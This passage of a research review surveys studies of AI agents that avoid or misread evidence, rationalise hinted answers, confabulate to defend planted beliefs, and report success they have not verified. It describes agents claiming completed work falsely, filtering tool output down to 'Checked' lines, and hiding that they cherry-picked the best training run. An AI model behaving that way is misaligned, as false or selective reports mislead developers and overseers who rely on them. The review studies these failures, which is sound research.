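The decisions are better evidence. When inspection was free, the models reversed 91 to 100 percent of the selected skips. After inspecting, they halted in at least 88 percent of the cases where the finding called for it, so they were generally willing to act on bad news.

### Records that are better left unread

Zhang tested whether AI agents can tell when looking at evidence would do harm, and several models looked anyway. In one of the test's 60 imaginary worlds, the agent wants a dragon dance to take place on Sunday and can travel back once to Saturday. The dance needs a golden dragon head on the troupe's van and the troupe at the right gate. There is a 70 percent chance that someone forgot the head, but the agent can go back and load it. A parade notice lists the right gate. A photo taken after the van left shows whether the head was left behind.

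In one version of the rules, reading a record only informs the agent. In the other, whatever the agent has read stays true after it travels back, so if it sees in the photo that the head is in the hall, it can no longer load the head onto the van. Under that rule, the best plan is to read the notice, ignore the photo and load the head, which guarantees success. An agent that looks at the photo succeeds only if the head was on the van all along, which has a 30 percent chance.

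In half of the worlds, the main test is a harmful record like the photo. In the other half, it is a record the agent should read, so an agent can't do well just by reading less. The table covers the worlds with a harmful record, and its figures are percentages of 360 attempts per model.

| Model | Read it when reading was harmless | Read it when reading was harmful | Success when reading was harmful | Read it despite a note on what it would fix |
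|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 36 | 4 | 89 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43 | 28 | 82 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 48 | 39 | 76 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41 | 56 | 67 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79 | 72 | 45 | 81 |

The best possible policy would have succeeded in 91 percent of attempts under the harmful rule. Haiku, Luna and Sonnet understood that rule, because after reading the wrong record they usually gave up the blocked change or tried it while predicting that it would fail. But they didn't apply the rule before reading. In one reply, Haiku worked out that it had a 60 percent chance of success if it travelled at once, and that one possible result of reading would make success impossible. It then read the record without comparing its chances with and without reading.

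Reminders made these three models less likely to read the harmful record. Adding a sentence to the rules saying that reading can make some changes impossible cut Luna's harmful reads by a third and Haiku's and Sonnet's by half. Placing the same reminder under every record cut the rates of harmful reads to 6, 3 and 1 percent, although the reminder didn't identify the harmful record. The models still read the useful records almost every time.

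These results count against a general reluctance to look. Both experiments might be explained by whether the drawback of looking was stated. Tafveez's models responded strongly to a drawback stated next to the evidence, while most of Zhang's models missed one they had to work out for themselves. However, the two experiments used different models, and Zhang's worlds are artificial. A language model drafted these worlds and fresh copies of it checked them, but no independent human readers have checked them. Rewording the rule also raised Sonnet's rate of harmful reading by 21 percentage points.

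Some agents also look at the evidence only after they have acted. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task was safe to carry out and the other contained a single change that should make the agent refuse or ask a question. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5 percent of pairs. Some agents cancelled a traveller's flight before checking whether a suitable replacement existed. This is bad planning but probably not avoidance, because the agents checked afterwards and reported the bad news.

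### Reasoning towards a fixed conclusion

An agent can also read every record and still protect a conclusion by choosing tests unlikely to refute it or by explaining the results away. In *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), models had to discover a hidden rule by testing examples. The share of tests that refuted the model's current hypothesis ranged from 18 percent for Llama-4-Maverick to 59 percent for GPT-OSS-20B.

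Looking at more contrary evidence doesn't always make an agent more accurate. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hypothesis before agents searched for information, and told some of them to look for evidence against it. With that instruction, a GLM model became 30 percentage points more accurate, though it opened hardly any more contrary evidence. A MiniMax model opened 7 points more but became 10.5 points less accurate. Failing to look at contrary evidence was therefore not the main problem for either model.

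In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied motivated reasoning, in which a model argues for an answer it has already settled on. They gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured answer A. They counted a response as motivated if the model switched to the hinted answer. They then set aside cases where the written reasoning mentioned the hint, and trained probes to recognise motivated responses from the models' internal states.

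Probes applied before the models had written any reasoning ranked a motivated response above a non-motivated one between 65 and 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In a simpler comparison, these early probes did about as well as GPT-5 nano did after reading the full reasoning. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano.

In one example, a probe's accuracy at identifying which answer the hint favoured was 99 percent at the start of the reasoning, barely above chance in the middle, and 95 percent near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it prepares its answer. But the probes don't show that these internal states cause the switch. An expert's opinion is also evidence, so following it may be reasonable, and the only fault would then be leaving it out of the explanation.

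Ordinary training can produce similar behaviour. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) found that models trained with standard reinforcement learning can develop motivated reasoning when later instructions conflict with what training rewarded.

Models also invent reasons for beliefs planted in them. Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, altered the internal states of six models so that each mistook the topic of a request. A model asked for a haiku about a cellphone might write one about a quark. When asked to repeat the request, the models gave the planted topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic. Even when a warning named the real topic, they wrote a correct haiku less than 5 percent of the time. One model invented a story about the user in 29 percent of its reasoning after a warning, for instance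 that the user had made a mistake and corrected it.

The models' defence of the quark resembles impaired awareness in Huntington's disease more than the choice of a pleasant belief. The models had nothing to gain from believing in the quark, and the alteration may have prevented them from reading the request properly. Models can therefore defend a false belief fluently without any motive for holding it, so a strained defence does not by itself show that a reward made the belief attractive.

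Research agents sometimes do the same with their own data. In one run described in *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), an agent correctly rejected a false claim the researchers had planted. It then defended its choice of measurement with three claims that its tables contradicted.

### Agents that test their work and miss the errors

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* that AI agents almost always test their work, even though they could avoid bad news by not testing it. The researchers gave ten models 89 tasks to complete by typing commands, and identified when each agent first had a complete solution. The agents then checked that solution in 99.5 percent of cases, although their basic instructions didn't tell them to.

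The checks were common but often missed faults. Luo and colleagues recreated each first solution and ran the official test on it. The agents had detected only 61 percent of the faulty solutions, and they repaired about half of those. When an agent's own check found nothing wrong, the solution was correct only 52 percent of the time. When a check reported an error, the solution was in fact faulty 93 percent of the time.

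This pattern could come from tests that are too lenient. A reward for confidence might favour such tests, as the prosecutor's example suggests, but an agent could equally write them because it misunderstood the task. An agent that misreads a requirement will usually repeat the mistake in its test.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It reports that coding agents had run tests in 99.7 percent of a sample of faulty submissions they had handed in without a warning. In 61 percent, the last test had passed and the agent had then claimed success. Running the project's existing tests was not associated with fewer unnoticed faults.

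### Why agents report success they have not verified

Agents that test their work may still claim more than the tests show. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of 435 reports that agents had written for real software developers. They also studied a separate set of 339 such claims that agents had admitted or corrected after a user objected, and 69 percent of these overstated what the work had achieved.

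The agents made many of these claims after doing real work. One passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but had sent its changes to the wrong place. Another tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it froze when the user tried it. A third ran a tool that looks for faults in code, kept only the lines of output containing the word "Checked", and reported that everything was clean, though a later check found a formatting error. This last case comes closest to information avoidance because the agent discarded output that could have contained bad news. However, it may have filtered the output only to shorten it.

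An agent may report success without checking its work because checking takes too much effort, because it has learned to end every task with a claim of success, or because training rewarded work that looked successful. Such training may also be how it learned to always claim success.

The burden of checking explains some skipped inspections in Tafveez's experiment, but it does not explain most false reports well. Luo and colleagues' agents ran the checks and drew the wrong conclusion from them. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), which compared agents' claims with the state of the apps they were using, found that false claims of success were more common on easier tasks. If agents made false claims because checking took too much effort, those claims should be more common on harder tasks. Still, an agent may put less effort into a task because it looks easy.

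A fixed habit of not looking is also unlikely. All four of Tafveez's models always looked when looking was free and created no duty, and Luo and colleagues' agents nearly always ran a check. A habit of claiming success remains possible. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), agents controlling simulated bodies sometimes reported success after making no progress. They may have misjudged the situation or routinely ended tasks by reporting success, and the experiment could not separate these explanations.

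In *AgentSWE* (2026), the records contradicted nine final reports by coding agents, and in all nine the agent had claimed that the work was complete. In four of these, the agent vouched for code it had never run in its final form. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted failure or partial completion. Careless mistakes should sometimes lead an agent to understate its success, so this pattern counts against carelessness as the whole explanation, though nine is a small number. The pattern fits both a habit of claiming success and a reward for appearing successful.

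The tendency is not universal. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), agents marked work as verified without adequate tests in only 22 to 32 of 510 runs (about 4 to 6 percent), depending on the setup. This rate is far below Yang and colleagues' 37 percent, partly because it covers one claim rather than everything in a report. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which agents began with attractive claims and withdrew them when the results were negative. Seven of 11 people in the study had expected the agents to select flattering results.

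*Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a study in which research agents ran many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result and barely mentioned that they had selected it, although their transcripts showed that they knew. These agents had seen the unfavourable evidence and left it out of the report, so neither ignorance of it nor the effort of gathering it explains the omission. A reward for good-looking results could explain it, but the study did not examine how the agents were trained.

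*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents often read only part of the evidence they needed and then reported that the work was complete. It suggests that graders may prefer reports that claim full coverage over those that admit gaps, in which case training penalises honesty. The paper did not test this, but it cites OpenAI's statement that o3 made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. In Tafveez's experiment, o3 also skipped inspections more often than any other model. It is unknown whether the same training caused both behaviours, and finding out would require comparing versions of one model trained with different graders.
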